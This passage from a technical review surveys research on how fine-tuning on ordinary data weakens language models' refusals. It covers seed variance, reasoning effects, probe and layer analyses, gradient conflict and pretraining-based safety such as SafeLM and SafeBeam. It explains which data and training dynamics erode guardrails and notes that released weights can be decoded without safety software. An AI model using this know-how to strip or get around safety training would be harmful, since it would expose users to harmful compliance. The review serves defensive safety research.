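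Fine-tuning can also make a model refuse less often while its answers become less harmful. On models trained on Alpaca, Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared Llama Guard, which detects harmful content, with a judge that only decides whether the model fulfilled the request. For Llama 3.2 1B, the share of harmful answers fell between the first and last epochs, while the share of fulfilled requests rose overall. A study that used only one of these judges could therefore report either improvement or erosion, depending on which judge it used.

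### Differences between identical runs

A single fine-tuning run is a poor guide to how a dataset affects refusal. Cao and colleagues compared LoRA runs that used the same model, data and settings but different random seeds, which control choices such as the order of the examples. Harmful compliance differed between runs by a median of 5 percentage points and by as much as 26. The widest gap was for Qwen3 14B fine-tuned on Code-Alpaca, where the model complied with 29 of the 288 test requests after one run and 103 after another. Full fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 8B on Dolly produced a wider gap of 31 points, with compliance rates of 53.5%, 68.8% and 84.4% across three seeds.

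Chance in the testing cannot explain these gaps, because all the models received the same requests and always gave their most probable answer. In 4 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset that Cao and colleagues trained with LoRA, one seed weakened refusal enough to meet their 10-point standard and another did not. A study with one run per dataset could easily rank two datasets in the wrong order.

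A fine-tuned model's measured safety also depends on which test is used and how it is run. Vishnubhotla and colleagues cite *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) for evidence that small changes in procedure, such as a different temperature when the model generates its answers, substantially affect the results. In *SafeTune*, the Llama 3.1 8B model trained on medical data had a refusal rate of 79.5% on HarmBench but 22.1% on AdvBench, so someone who ran only HarmBench would probably have released it.

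These problems make small differences hard to interpret, but they do not undermine the main finding. Fine-tuning on Alpaca weakened refusal with every seed in every model that Cao and colleagues tried, and a second judge from another company gave nearly the same compliance rates for the LoRA models.

### Reasoning and reinforcement learning

Nearly all research on erosion concerns supervised fine-tuning, but developers now also use reinforcement learning to improve an aligned model's mathematics or programming. The clearest controlled evidence that this can weaken refusal comes from an experiment in which Lu and colleagues rewarded a small model for correct arithmetic. Because they tested only one model, the experiment does not show how common the effect is.

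Released models give a mixed picture. Latif and colleagues followed two versions of Olmo 3 7B through their training stages. The table shows the share of unsafe final answers after SFT and at the end of training, which for both versions included DPO followed by reinforcement learning:

| Version | Test | After SFT | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | SORRY-Bench | 3.0% | 3.9% |
| Instruct | AILuminate | 4.8% | 9.8% |
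| Think | SORRY-Bench | 8.9% | 7.6% |
| Think | AILuminate | 13.8% | 15.3% |

In this model family, preference training with DPO raised the unsafe rate in both versions, and reinforcement learning then lowered it on SORRY-Bench. The largest change was on AILuminate, where the Instruct model's unsafe rate doubled between SFT and the end of training. These figures come from single released models whose training data changed from stage to stage, so the effect of reinforcement learning alone cannot be determined from them.

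Think was less safe than Instruct at every stage that Latif and colleagues compared. The two models had different training data, but the act of reasoning may also contribute. To test this, Latif and colleagues used Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without reasoning first. Switching reasoning on raised the share of unsafe final answers at all four sizes:

| Qwen3 model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
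|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| 1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| 4B | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| 8B | 18.3% | 20.0% |

The weights were the same in both modes, so the difference between them is not erosion, but it makes erosion harder to measure. A model that has learned to reason may score as less safe partly because it now writes out its reasoning before each answer. Comparing it with the original model in a single mode would mix this effect with any change in the guardrail.

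Conversely, fine-tuning can stop a model that already reasons from doing so. Cao and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on the same five datasets. Before fine-tuning, it completed its reasoning for 249 of 288 harmful requests and complied with 44% of the requests. After training on instruction data, whose answers contain no reasoning, it almost entirely stopped reasoning. Cao and colleagues left it out of their main results because they could not tell how much of any change in compliance came from weaker refusal and how much from the missing reasoning.

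Open models also show their reasoning to the user, so a response can be unsafe even if it ends in a refusal. Latif and colleagues therefore score the reasoning and the answer separately. Scoring only the final answers can miss erosion that appears in the reasoning.

### Fine-tuned models in actual use

Companies train models on their own records, which are less tidy than research datasets. *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* tested several models before and after fine-tuning on 5,000 real pairs of customer support messages about bookings. On average, the share of SORRY-Bench's harmful requests that the models strongly refused fell from 42.6% to below 10%, and many refusals turned into harmful compliance. The damage was worst when the messages still contained customers' personal information, some of which then appeared in the models' harmful answers. This suggests that single-purpose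 customer service data can do as much damage as a general instruction dataset.

Surveys of models that other people have fine-tuned and released find less consistent effects. In *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*, Khan, Winecoff and colleagues (2026) studied 100 models, including widely used medical and legal models and some they fine-tuned themselves. Measured safety often changed a great deal, but many models improved on some tests and got worse on others. They conclude that the original model's safety results are not enough to judge the safety of its fine-tuned versions.

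Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, examined models from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing model weights. They scored each model separately on refusing misuse, refusing help with cyberattacks, answering harmless requests and general ability. Among versions of Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, two models trained to use software tools lost 1.1 and 5.7 points on refusing misuse, and a programming model lost 3.1. Vikhr-Instruct, a general instruction model, gained 6.2 points. The programming model also gained 12.6 points on answering harmless requests, so its training seems to have made it more compliant in general.

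General ability fell by 5 to 12 points in all four of these models. In three, it fell more than the misuse score did, so some of the measured changes in safety may come from worse answers. Another version, whose maker had deliberately removed refusal, lost only 1.9 points on misuse, which suggests that the score misses some real damage. Han and Takahashi also favoured models with good documentation, so we can infer little from their sample about the typical model on the site.

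Results vary widely even among medical models. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) tested medical safety in multi-turn Japanese conversations. The II-Medical models scored lower than the Qwen3 models they came from. The score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 at 8 billion weights, and by more at 32 billion. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 14 medical models with general-purpose counterparts and found no significant difference overall. Seven of the medical models had lower violation rates. The UltraMedical models were consistently safer than their counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models were less safe. The small version of Google's MedGemma was less safe than its counterpart, and the large version was safer.

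A comparison of released models can't isolate the effect of the medical data, because some developers may also have added safety examples or further preference training. A medical model that is safer than its counterpart may therefore have lost part of its original guardrail during fine-tuning and gained a new one before release.

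## Why refusal weakens: what changes inside the model

When Llama 3.1 8B Instruct starts complying with requests to plan a bank robbery after training on ordinary instructions, it may no longer distinguish those requests from harmless ones, or it may still distinguish them but no longer refuse as a result. Measuring the refusal rate can't show which has happened, but the repair depends on it. If the model has lost the distinction, it must relearn what counts as harmful. Otherwise, it only needs to relearn to refuse the requests it already recognizes as harmful.

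### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

The refusal direction separates a model's average hidden states on harmful requests from those on harmless ones. Researchers often used it to measure both harmfulness and refusal, but Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that aligned models represent the two separately.

They read the hidden states at two positions. The first is the request's last token, where the model has processed the whole request but not the template tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn. The hidden state there mostly tracks whether the request is harmful. The second is the chat template's last token, where the model computes the first token of its answer. The hidden state there mostly tracks whether the model will refuse.

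To test whether the two signals have different effects, Zhao and colleagues added each direction to the models' hidden states. Adding the harmfulness direction led models to treat harmless instructions as harmful. Adding the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing whether the model represented the instruction as harmful. In their LessWrong summary, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, they note that a model may internally represent an instruction as harmless and still refuse it. This could describe many cases of over-refusal.

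They also fine-tuned models on compliant answers to harmful requests, which barely changed the harmfulness signal. *HARC* (2026) builds on the same separation and trains models to couple the two directions, so that recognising harm leads more reliably to refusing. Neither result shows the effect of fine-tuning on benign data.

### Freezing the aligned model's probes

Cao and colleagues tested benign data on the 138 fine-tuned models whose refusal rates they had measured. For each of the eight aligned models, they trained linear probes on 432 harmful and 432 harmless requests, with one probe per layer at each of the two positions. They then applied the probes to the fine-tuned models without retraining them, using 288 new requests of each kind.

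A frozen probe tests whether the information is still there in the form the aligned model used, whereas a probe retrained on each fine-tuned model would show only that it was there in some form.

On the aligned models, the probes sorted requests almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.998. So high a score leaves little room to compare models, so Cao and colleagues also measured how far apart the two groups were:

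separation = (mean score on harmful − mean score on harmless) / spread of the scores

Retention is the separation in the fine-tuned model divided by the separation in the aligned model, so 1 means no change. The table gives median retention for the 84 models whose harmful compliance rose by at least 10 points and the 54 whose compliance did not:

| Fine-tuned models | Request's last token | Template's last token |
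|---|---|---|
| Refusal weakened | 1.03 | 0.38 |
| Refusal kept | 1.01 | 0.87 |

At the request's last token, retention was between 0.97 and 1.13 in every model, including the version of Ministral 8B that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. In models with weakened refusal, the hidden states at that token typically moved by about half the distance between the aligned model's harmful and harmless averages, but this movement preserved the separation along the probe's direction.

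In all eight models, every version that had lost refusal had lower retention at the template's last token than every version of the same model that had kept it. OLMo 2 13B, the only model whose refusal weakened after training on GSM8K, had lower retention after that training (0.20 to 0.23) than any other LoRA model. The change in retention therefore depends on what happened to refusal and not simply on the kind of training data.

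However, retention does not predict harmful compliance across different models. Versions of Qwen3 32B that became 11 to 20 points more compliant kept 0.57 to 0.76 of their separation. Five versions of Gemma 3 12B kept only 0.42 to 0.50, although their compliance rose by at most 8 points.

### How the separation shrinks

At the template's last token, the scores of harmful requests moved towards the harmless side, while the scores of harmless requests stayed where they were. In models with weakened refusal, the gap between the two averages shrank to a median of 0.53 of its original size. The spread of the scores grew by a factor of 1.30, because some harmful requests moved much further than others. Together these give

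0.53 / 1.30 ≈ 0.41

This is close to the reported median of 0.38. The two may differ slightly because each is a separate median over the models.

An example with invented numbers shows what this does to a detector. Suppose the scores for harmless and harmful requests follow bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1. Harmless requests average 0 and harmful ones average 10, so a threshold of 5 catches practically all harmful requests. After fine-tuning, harmful requests average 5.3 with a standard deviation of 1.3. The old threshold now misses about 41% of them, but a new threshold of 2.65 would miss about 2%.

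Cao and colleagues found much the same in the real models. After fine-tuning, the aligned model's threshold missed a median of 39% of harmful requests at the template's last token and at most 3% at the request's last token. At the template's last token, it never flagged a harmless request, and the AUC stayed at 0.981 or higher. So fine-tuning moved harmful requests closer to harmless ones without mixing the two groups.

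Individual requests moved by very different amounts. The next table follows three of them through one Alpaca run of Llama 3.1 8B, on a scale where the aligned model's average is 0 for harmless requests and 1 for harmful ones:

| Subject of the request | Request's last token | Template's last token | Answer after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools for collecting email addresses | 0.84 → 0.90 | 0.65 → 0.01 | Complies |
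| Stealing personal information | 1.23 → 1.37 | 0.97 → 0.99 | Stock refusal |
| Growing resistant bacteria at home | 0.81 → 0.85 | 0.97 → 0.30 | Declines with a warning |

Across the models with weakened refusal, the requests they carried out had a median position of 0.39 at the template's last token, compared with 0.62 for those they still refused. The aligned model's scores poorly predicted which requests would later be carried out, so fine-tuning did more than make the models comply with requests that were already borderline.

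### Whether the probes measure harm

Cao and colleagues took their harmful and harmless requests from different collections, so a probe could partly learn the style of each collection rather than harm. The aligned models' probes were noticeably weaker on harmful and ordinary requests from other collections, with an AUC of 0.83 to 0.96. Median retention in models with weakened refusal was 0.84 at the request's last token and 0.46 at the template's last token. Retention still differs between the two positions, but "fully intact" is too strong for unfamiliar requests.

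Harmless prompts that sound harmful help show what the model represents at each position. At the template's last token, the aligned models' probes flagged 47% to 83% of such prompts from OR-Bench, many of which aligned models tend to refuse. At the request's last token, they flagged only 1% to 6%. This supports Zhao and colleagues' view that the template position reflects an inclination to refuse. But the threshold used at the request's last token also caught only 27% to 51% of harmful requests from new collections, so it does not detect harm reliably.

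Any fine-tuning somewhat changes the model's activations at the template's last token, because the model learns new first words for its answers. As a control, Cao and colleagues froze a probe that detects longer-than-usual requests. At that token, the probe retained a median of 0.72 where the model had kept refusal and 0.58 where refusal had weakened. The harmfulness probe's figures, 0.87 and 0.38, are much further apart, so general disturbance does not explain the gap between them.

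Some of the loss is a change in how the model encodes what the probe detects. When Cao and colleagues retrained the probe on each fine-tuned model, retention at the template's last token rose from 0.38 to 0.67 where refusal had weakened, but retraining did not recover the rest.

### Information the model may not use

A hidden state can contain information that doesn't affect what the model does. For example, the length probe could distinguish long requests from short ones fairly well at the template's last token, but this doesn't show that the model refuses requests because of their length. Similarly, a probe can detect harmfulness at the request's last token even if the rest of the fine-tuned model doesn't use that information.

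The change at the template's last token is also hard to interpret. The model's state there must differ depending on whether it is about to write "1." or "I can't", so the change could correlate with compliance partly because it reflects the coming response, without explaining why the model complies.

Two details count against reading it only that way. The models with weakened refusal diverged from the others well before the last layer, starting between 30% and 69% of the way through. The internal change also came before most of the change in behaviour. After 25 of 200 steps, median retention had fallen to 0.50, near its final value of 0.45, while harmful compliance had risen by less than half of its eventual increase. This order would be expected if the internal change caused the weaker refusal, but it could also arise if both had a common cause and refusal gave way only after passing some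 threshold. Cao and colleagues make no causal claim about either position.

### Interventions in the late layers

To test cause and effect, researchers have to change the hidden states and see how the output changes. Guo and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct after extra safety training and full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples. The fine-tuning raised harmful compliance from 0% to 85.7% in the most severe case.

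They first used a method called the logit lens, which converts the hidden state at each layer into scores for the next token, as if that layer were the last. At every layer they calculated

margin = highest score of a refusal token − highest score of a compliance token

In the safety-trained model, the refusal score became higher than the compliance score near the output. After fine-tuning, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and ended higher.

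Guo and colleagues then copied hidden states between the safety-trained and fine-tuned models, one layer at a time, at the position where the answer begins. Copying the final layer's state from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the refusal margin, and copying in the other direction made the margin negative. They conclude that most of the damage takes effect in the final layer.

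This conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. The final hidden state is the last thing the model computes before it scores the next token, so copying it almost guarantees the same scores. The result would be similar even if the damage had begun much earlier. The weaker effect of copying earlier layers is more informative, because it suggests that the late layers still contributed. Cao and colleagues found that the change was visible by the middle of the network in five of their eight models, so "late layers" is probably a better description than "final layer".

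### Sensitivity of the weights

Guo and colleagues have a separate argument for the late layers, based on how strongly refusal depends on small changes to the weights. For each weight matrix, they calculate

F = average of g gᵀ

where g is the gradient of the log-probability of a refusal, the list of numbers showing how it responds to each weight. F is called the Fisher information matrix. Its largest eigenvalue, which they call sharpness, is high if a small change in some direction would strongly affect refusals.

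In the original model, a few directions accounted for a larger share of the sensitivity for refusals than for science answers. Extra safety training then reduced the sharpness for refusals about 100-fold in most layers. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, sharpness kept falling in the middle layers but rose by a factor of 11.2 in the last layer's MLP output matrix, compared with 1.2 in a similar test with science questions. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that fine-tuning disrupts the link between recognising harm and refusing in the layers near the output.

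The rise in F could be a result of weaker refusal rather than its cause. The gradient is proportional to the probability not assigned to the correct token, so if that token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.97, the gradient roughly triples and F grows about ninefold. Any model that had come to assign lower probability to its refusals would show such a rise. This does not explain why F fell in the middle layers, so the location of the change is better evidence than its size.

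The damage to the same Llama model also extended beyond safety. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 66.5% to 52.5%. Guessing would score about 25%, so the model lost roughly a third of its advantage over chance. The damage to Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct was more selective. After the equivalent training, it complied with 72.4% of harmful requests, but its MMLU score fell by only 3 points.

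How the model learned to refuse made little difference to whether its refusals survived. Guo and colleagues report in an appendix that safety training with DPO instead of SFT also brought harmful compliance down to 0%, but training on 100 Alpaca examples then raised it to 67.0%.

### Restoring refusal with a few examples

If refusal is disconnected rather than erased, it should be easy to restore. Guo and colleagues found that after fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, ten safety examples reduced harmful compliance to 0% in both the Llama and Qwen models. After fine-tuning on 5,000 benign examples, 50 safety examples were enough.

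They also restored some refusals without any training, by starting the model's answer with an apology:

| Extra safety training for Llama 3.1 8B | After 100 Alpaca examples | With an apology supplied |
|---|---|---|
| 256 examples | 85.7% | 34.9% |
| About 10,000 examples | 59.6% | 2.1% |

An apology contains no information about safety, so the model must already have been able to continue it with a refusal. But Qi and colleagues found that an apology also sharply reduced harmful compliance in two base models, so some of the effect in the table may come from pre-training. The difference between the two rows is more informative, because the same apology worked much better in the model with more safety training, which suggests that part of that training had survived.

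The quick recovery from ten examples needs a similar comparison. If ten examples worked as well on an instruction-tuned model that had never received safety training, the recovery would show only that models learn to refuse easily, and it would not be evidence that earlier safety training had survived. Guo and colleagues do not report this test, or how often the repaired models refuse harmless requests. A model that refuses too much could also score 0%. The models mostly kept their general ability, though two lost 11 and 13 points on a test of yes-or-no questions.

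The probes, the logit lens and the repairs all suggest that, after benign fine-tuning, the model still carries information about harm, but that this information has less influence on the start of its answer. They do not explain why training on ordinary data weakens that influence.

### Overlap between safety data and task data

Hsiung and colleagues suggest that refusal weakens because the data for safety training resemble the data for the later task. If the two datasets produce similar hidden states, they argue, training on the task will change the same weights that safety training used and overwrite what it taught. A guardrail built from examples unlike the task should therefore last longer.

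They tested this in four steps:

1. They ran the safety examples and the task examples through a model that had learned to follow instructions but had received no safety training, and recorded the hidden state at the last token of each answer.
2. For each safety example, they averaged its cosine similarity to the task examples. This measure is 1 when two hidden states point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.
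3. They chose 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples that were the most similar to the task, the least similar, or random.
4. They trained a base model on general instructions plus one of these subsets, fine-tuned it on the task, and measured harmful compliance on HEx-PHI.

The two benign tasks were Alpaca and SAMSum, the set of dialogue summaries. Each cell below gives harmful compliance after task fine-tuning for similar, random and dissimilar safety examples, in that order:

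| Base model and number of safety examples | Alpaca | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, 5,000 | 44.7 / 41.3 / 39.7 | 39.0 / 36.7 / 35.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, 1,000 | 48.3 / 56.3 / 45.3 | 55.0 / 48.7 / 47.7 |
| Llama 2 13B, 5,000 | 52.8 / 53.3 / 48.7 | 80.3 / 76.3 / 70.0 |
| Llama 2 13B, 1,000 | 56.0 / 59.3 / 50.3 | 85.7 / 80.0 / 77.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 5,000 | 76.0 / 71.0 / 68.0 | 81.7 / 79.7 / 76.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 1,000 | 80.7 / 69.7 / 68.3 | 88.3 / 84.0 / 68.3 |
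| Gemma 2 9B, 5,000 | 65.7 / 66.3 / 62.3 | 64.7 / 63.7 / 58.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 1,000 | 79.0 / 81.3 / 77.7 | 60.7 / 59.0 / 58.7 |

Dissimilar safety examples gave the lowest harmful compliance in all 16 comparisons. The gap between similar and dissimilar examples averages 6.6 points across the table. Hsiung and colleagues report a maximum benefit of 10.33 points, which matches Llama 2 13B on SAMSum with 5,000 examples, but their appendix shows a 20-point gap for Gemma 2 2B on the same task.

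Random examples should fall between similar and dissimilar ones. They did for SAMSum, but for Alpaca they did worse than similar ones in five of eight comparisons, by 8 points with Llama 2 7B and 1,000 examples. Alpaca covers so many subjects that average similarity to the whole dataset may mean little. The result could also be due to chance, since Cao and colleagues found that runs with different seeds but otherwise identical settings often differ by about 5 points.

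Part of the benefit also existed before any task fine-tuning. Llama 2 13B models trained on 5,000 similar safety examples started with 16.7% harmful compliance on average, compared with 10.3% for models trained on 5,000 dissimilar ones. This 6.3-point gap is more than half of the 10.33-point gap measured after fine-tuning. The initial gap averaged about 4.5 points across all the models, so dissimilar examples may have produced a better guardrail from the start. Gemma 2 2B is an exception, because only 2 points of its large gap existed before fine-tuning.

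The amount of safety data made a larger and more consistent difference. In seven of eight comparisons, models trained on all of the roughly 7,700 safety examples complied with fewer harmful requests than models trained on only the 5,000 examples least similar to the task. A developer would therefore usually do better to keep the similar examples than to discard them.

Hsiung and colleagues also propose that a fine-tuning set does more damage when its examples resemble one another. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 Alpaca examples from a single cluster, and harmful compliance reached 56.3%, compared with 40.7% for the 100 Alpaca examples most similar to harmful data. But they chose a cluster of requests for lists, so the list format could be the cause. Fine-tuning on GSM8K, which is also uniform, did little harm to most of Cao and colleagues' models.

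### Gradient conflict

Another explanation looks at the updates themselves. If g_task is the gradient of the task loss and g_safety the gradient of a loss that measures refusal, one small step of size η on the task changes the safety loss by about

−η × (g_task · g_safety)

If the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, which is called gradient conflict, their dot product is negative and the safety loss rises. In practice, researchers often look for benign examples whose gradients resemble those of harmful examples, as Luxi He and colleagues did, or for outliers, as Zihan Guan and colleagues did.

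If conflict from a few such examples is what breaks refusal, leaving them out should preserve it. Guo and colleagues used both methods to select the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on them, and compared the result with 100 random examples:

| Extra safety training | Least conflict, He's method | Least conflict, Guan's method | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
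| None | 52.7% | 66.7% | 76.2% |
| 256 examples | 54.2% | 61.8% | 83.0% |
| About 10,000 examples | 54.6% | 70.6% | 63.4% |

Refusal collapsed whichever examples were chosen, but the choice could substantially affect how severe the collapse was. In the model with 256 extra safety examples, He's method reduced harmful compliance by almost 29 points. Guan's method was less reliable and did worse than random selection in the model with the most safety training.

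Guo and colleagues conclude that conflict makes the damage worse but is not necessary for it. Their experiment shows that a few bad examples don't do all the harm, but not that the damage can occur without any conflict, because the 100 least conflicting examples in Alpaca may still conflict with safety to some extent. The table ranks these examples but doesn't report how much conflict remains.

### Damage without an initial conflict

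Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer a reason why fine-tuning could weaken refusal even if its first updates did not conflict with safety at all. Refusal may be sensitive to changes in only a few directions, and fine-tuning follows a curved path that may lead into them. Random updates should be almost harmless by comparison. If a model has 8 billion weights and 1,000 sensitive directions, a random update would put on average only one eight-millionth of its squared length into those directions.

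Their theorem treats each skill, such as refusing, separately. It measures damage as the drop in the average log-probability of ideal answers, and makes one main assumption and three further conditions:

- **Optimal start:** before fine-tuning, the model's answers match the ideal answers exactly. An appendix replaces this with a weaker condition on how the loss behaves near the starting point.
- **Few sensitive directions:** the large eigenvalues of F belong to a small set of directions.
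- **No initial conflict:** the first fine-tuning gradient is almost at right angles to those directions.
- **Curvature coupling:** as training proceeds, the gradient turns towards the sensitive directions with a strength of at least γ.

The argument also replaces separate training steps with a smooth path. After a short time t, the weights have moved by

Δ = −t g + (t²/2) H g + terms of order t³

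where g is the first gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss. The term −t g contributes almost nothing in the sensitive directions, because there is no initial conflict. The curvature term does contribute, and after weighting by sensitivity its size is at least γt²/2. Near the starting point, damage is half the square of this weighted movement, so

damage ≥ ½ × (γt²/2)² = γ²t⁴ / 8

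approximately. Doubling the training time multiplies this bound by 2⁴, or 16, and tripling it multiplies the bound by 81. Damage could therefore seem to appear suddenly even though it grows smoothly. The formula gives a minimum, so actual damage can grow faster. If the first gradient does conflict with safety, for example, Springer and colleagues expect damage to grow with the square of time from the beginning.

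The proof has a gap in its last step. The formula for damage leaves out a remainder of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small. At t = 0.1, t³ is 0.001 and t⁴ is 0.0001, so subtracting the remainder could invalidate the bound. The gap may be fixable, because damage measured this way cannot be negative and so has no cubic term along a direction in which it is exactly flat. The published proof does not include that argument.

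Nor do the experiments test the fourth-power law. Springer and colleagues consider the curvature term too expensive to compute, so they did not measure γ. They instead fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B, and calculated how much the total change in the weights overlapped with the sensitive directions:

overlap = Δᵀ F Δ

using a compressed version of both. With full fine-tuning, the overlap mostly distinguished benign datasets from harmful ones and from sets of bad financial or medical advice. It failed to pick out 100 Alpaca examples chosen for their damage, and it did not work clearly with LoRA. Because the calculation needs the finished weights, it can warn a developer before safety testing but not before training.

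Their own results also show that damage is not inevitable. On a judge's harmfulness scale of 1 to 5, Llama 3.2 3B scored 1.11 before fine-tuning and 1.10 after LoRA training on either SAMSum or 100 GSM8K problems. Qwen3 1.7B went from 1.24 to 3.63 after the same GSM8K training, which adds to the conflicting evidence about that dataset.

Cao and colleagues' measurements suggest that a fourth-power law could apply only within roughly the first 25 steps. They found about two-fifths of the rise in harmful compliance by step 25, whereas a fourth-power law that held for all 200 steps would put only 1/4,096 of the damage there. Between steps 25 and 50, the rise doubled instead of growing sixteenfold, and after that it slowed.

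This does not refute the theorem, which covers only a short initial period and concerns log-probabilities, not the share of requests a model carries out. The experiments also used an optimiser that adjusts the size of each update, and the smooth path does not include this adjustment. But any fourth-power growth must have ended within the first few dozen steps, and probably sooner. To look for it, researchers would need to record the log-probability of refusals after each of those steps and estimate γ for the same model.

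## Putting safety into pre-training

Fine-tuning on a few hundred ordinary examples can undo much of the effect of safety training, and one suspected reason is that safety training comes late and uses little data. A guardrail might last longer if the model learned it during pre-training, from text spread over hundreds of billions of tokens. Maini and colleagues tested this with SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-weight model that follows the recipe of SmolLM2, an open model family. They changed the pre-training text but kept the next-token objective.

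### Five changes to the training text

Maini and colleagues first scored the text for safety. GPT-4o-mini rated a sample of web pages from 0 (safe) to 5. They trained a small classifier on such ratings, ran it over the corpus alongside a Qwen model, and kept the higher of the two scores. Taking the higher score catches more harmful text but causes more false alarms. They also tried Llama 3.1 8B but rejected it. It gave a 4 to an article about a student's motorised sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation.

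The next three changes make harmful pages safer to train on. Llama 3.1 8B rewrote pages with scores of 1 to 3 to add context. For instance, a page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong. The rewritten text totals more than 100 billion tokens.

The researchers turned pages with scores of 4 or 5 into refusal dialogues, in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other politely declines, explains why and sometimes offers an alternative. They often replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with names or occupations for variety. They then had the same Llama model rewrite these dialogues as moral education articles in the style of educational websites, so that the reasons for refusing also appear outside conversations.

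The last change adds warning tags. Software inserts a special token at random positions in unsafe text, amounting to 5% of its length, and never in safe text. The model therefore learns to expect the tag when the text is harmful. A decoding method called SafeBeam uses this expectation when the model answers. Ordinary beam search extends several partial answers at once and keeps the most probable ones. SafeBeam first discards the half of the candidates after which the tag is most likely to come next. Here is an invented example with four candidates for the opening word, where the software keeps only one:

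| Candidate | Probability | Chance that the tag comes next |
|---|---|---|
| "First" | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| "Sure" | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| "I" | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| "That" | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Ordinary beam search would choose "First". SafeBeam drops "First" and "Sure", then chooses "I", which may well begin a refusal. The association between harm and the tag is stored in the model's weights, but SafeBeam is separate software, so someone who downloads the weights can decode without it.

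### Harmful compliance after training on mathematics

Maini and colleagues gave every version of the model nearly the same instruction and safety training, after which all of them complied with very few harmful requests. They then fine-tuned the models on GSM8K and tested them again:

| Pre-training data | Harmful compliance after GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
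| Rewritten text added | 33.6% |
| Refusal dialogues added | 25.1% |
| Moral education added | 20.0% |
| Tags and SafeBeam added | about 8.4% |

The paper's headline result, a fall from 38.8% to 8.4%, therefore compares models after benign fine-tuning. Before that fine-tuning, the aligned models hardly differed. In a separate test, base models had to continue the beginning of a harmful text, and the rate was 44% with standard pre-training and 11% with safety pre-training.

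The fall from 38.8% to 20.0% is the best evidence that the training text itself strengthened the guardrail, because it did not depend on SafeBeam. General ability was nearly unchanged. The average over nine standard tests was 42.8% for the model trained on raw text and 42.9% for the one trained with rewriting, refusals and moral education.

The last step is harder to interpret because it changes both the training and the decoding. Maini and colleagues also compared a model trained with tags from pre-training onward (about 8%) with one where tags were first added in instruction training (about 30%). But the 8% figure seems to come from the model trained with the full recipe, while the other model had standard pre-training. Much of the gap may therefore come from the rewritten text and the refusals.

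A more basic problem is that the safety-pre-trained models were trained on refusals earlier and also on far more of them. A fair test of timing would give two models the same safety text, one early in training and one late.

### When to start

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, came close to this test. They pre-trained models of the same size as SafeLM on 600 billion tokens. Each model began with safe text only and switched to the data with safety interventions after 0%, 20% or 60% of its training, or never. The table shows which starting point gave the lowest harmful compliance:

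| Stage of the model | Ordinary sampling | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After GSM8K | about 20% | 0% |

SafeBeam worked best when the tags were present from the start, probably because the model had longer to learn what they mean. With ordinary sampling, training first on plain, safe text seemed to help. Sam and colleagues conclude that starting earlier is generally better, which holds for the comparison between 20% and 60% after fine-tuning but not for ordinary sampling in general.

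The amounts of safety text also differed, as Sam and colleagues acknowledge. A model that switches at 20% trains on the new mixture for 480 billion tokens, while one that switches at 60% trains on it for only 240 billion. The earlier start could have done better because it included more safety text. Quantity cannot explain why 20% did better than 0%, since the model that started at 0% had the most safety text. But the study's error bars cover repeated sampling of answers from one model, not repeated pre-training, so small differences between starting points may be due to chance.

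A linear probe on the models' last layer also separated safe from unsafe web text more accurately when the interventions started earlier, especially with tags. However, Cao and colleagues' results show that a model can keep this distinction internally and still stop refusing.

### Removing text and removing knowledge

Training only on the safest text gave the worst result in Maini and colleagues' experiment. The least safe of Sam and colleagues' base models was also the one trained without the interventions. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model trained without harmful material does not learn how to respond to it.

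In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) show another way filtering can fail. They pre-trained models with 135 million weights on text about an artificial world of invented compounds and medical outcomes, some of them dangerous. Stating that a compound causes a dangerous outcome counts as acceptable, because a patient may need to know about side effects. The only harmful case is the reverse, when someone names a dangerous outcome and asks what would cause it.

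Removing every harmful reverse statement did not stop the model from answering such questions. It had learned from harmless examples how to turn a relation around, and it could do the same with the dangerous ones. Li and colleagues measured how often the models gave a correct harmful answer, first when the researchers supplied the answer's opening and then after fine-tuning on harmless questions:

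| Treatment of the pre-training text | Opening supplied | After benign fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful reverse statements removed | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Harmful reverse statements rewritten with a warning | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Everything about dangerous outcomes removed | near 0% | near 0% |

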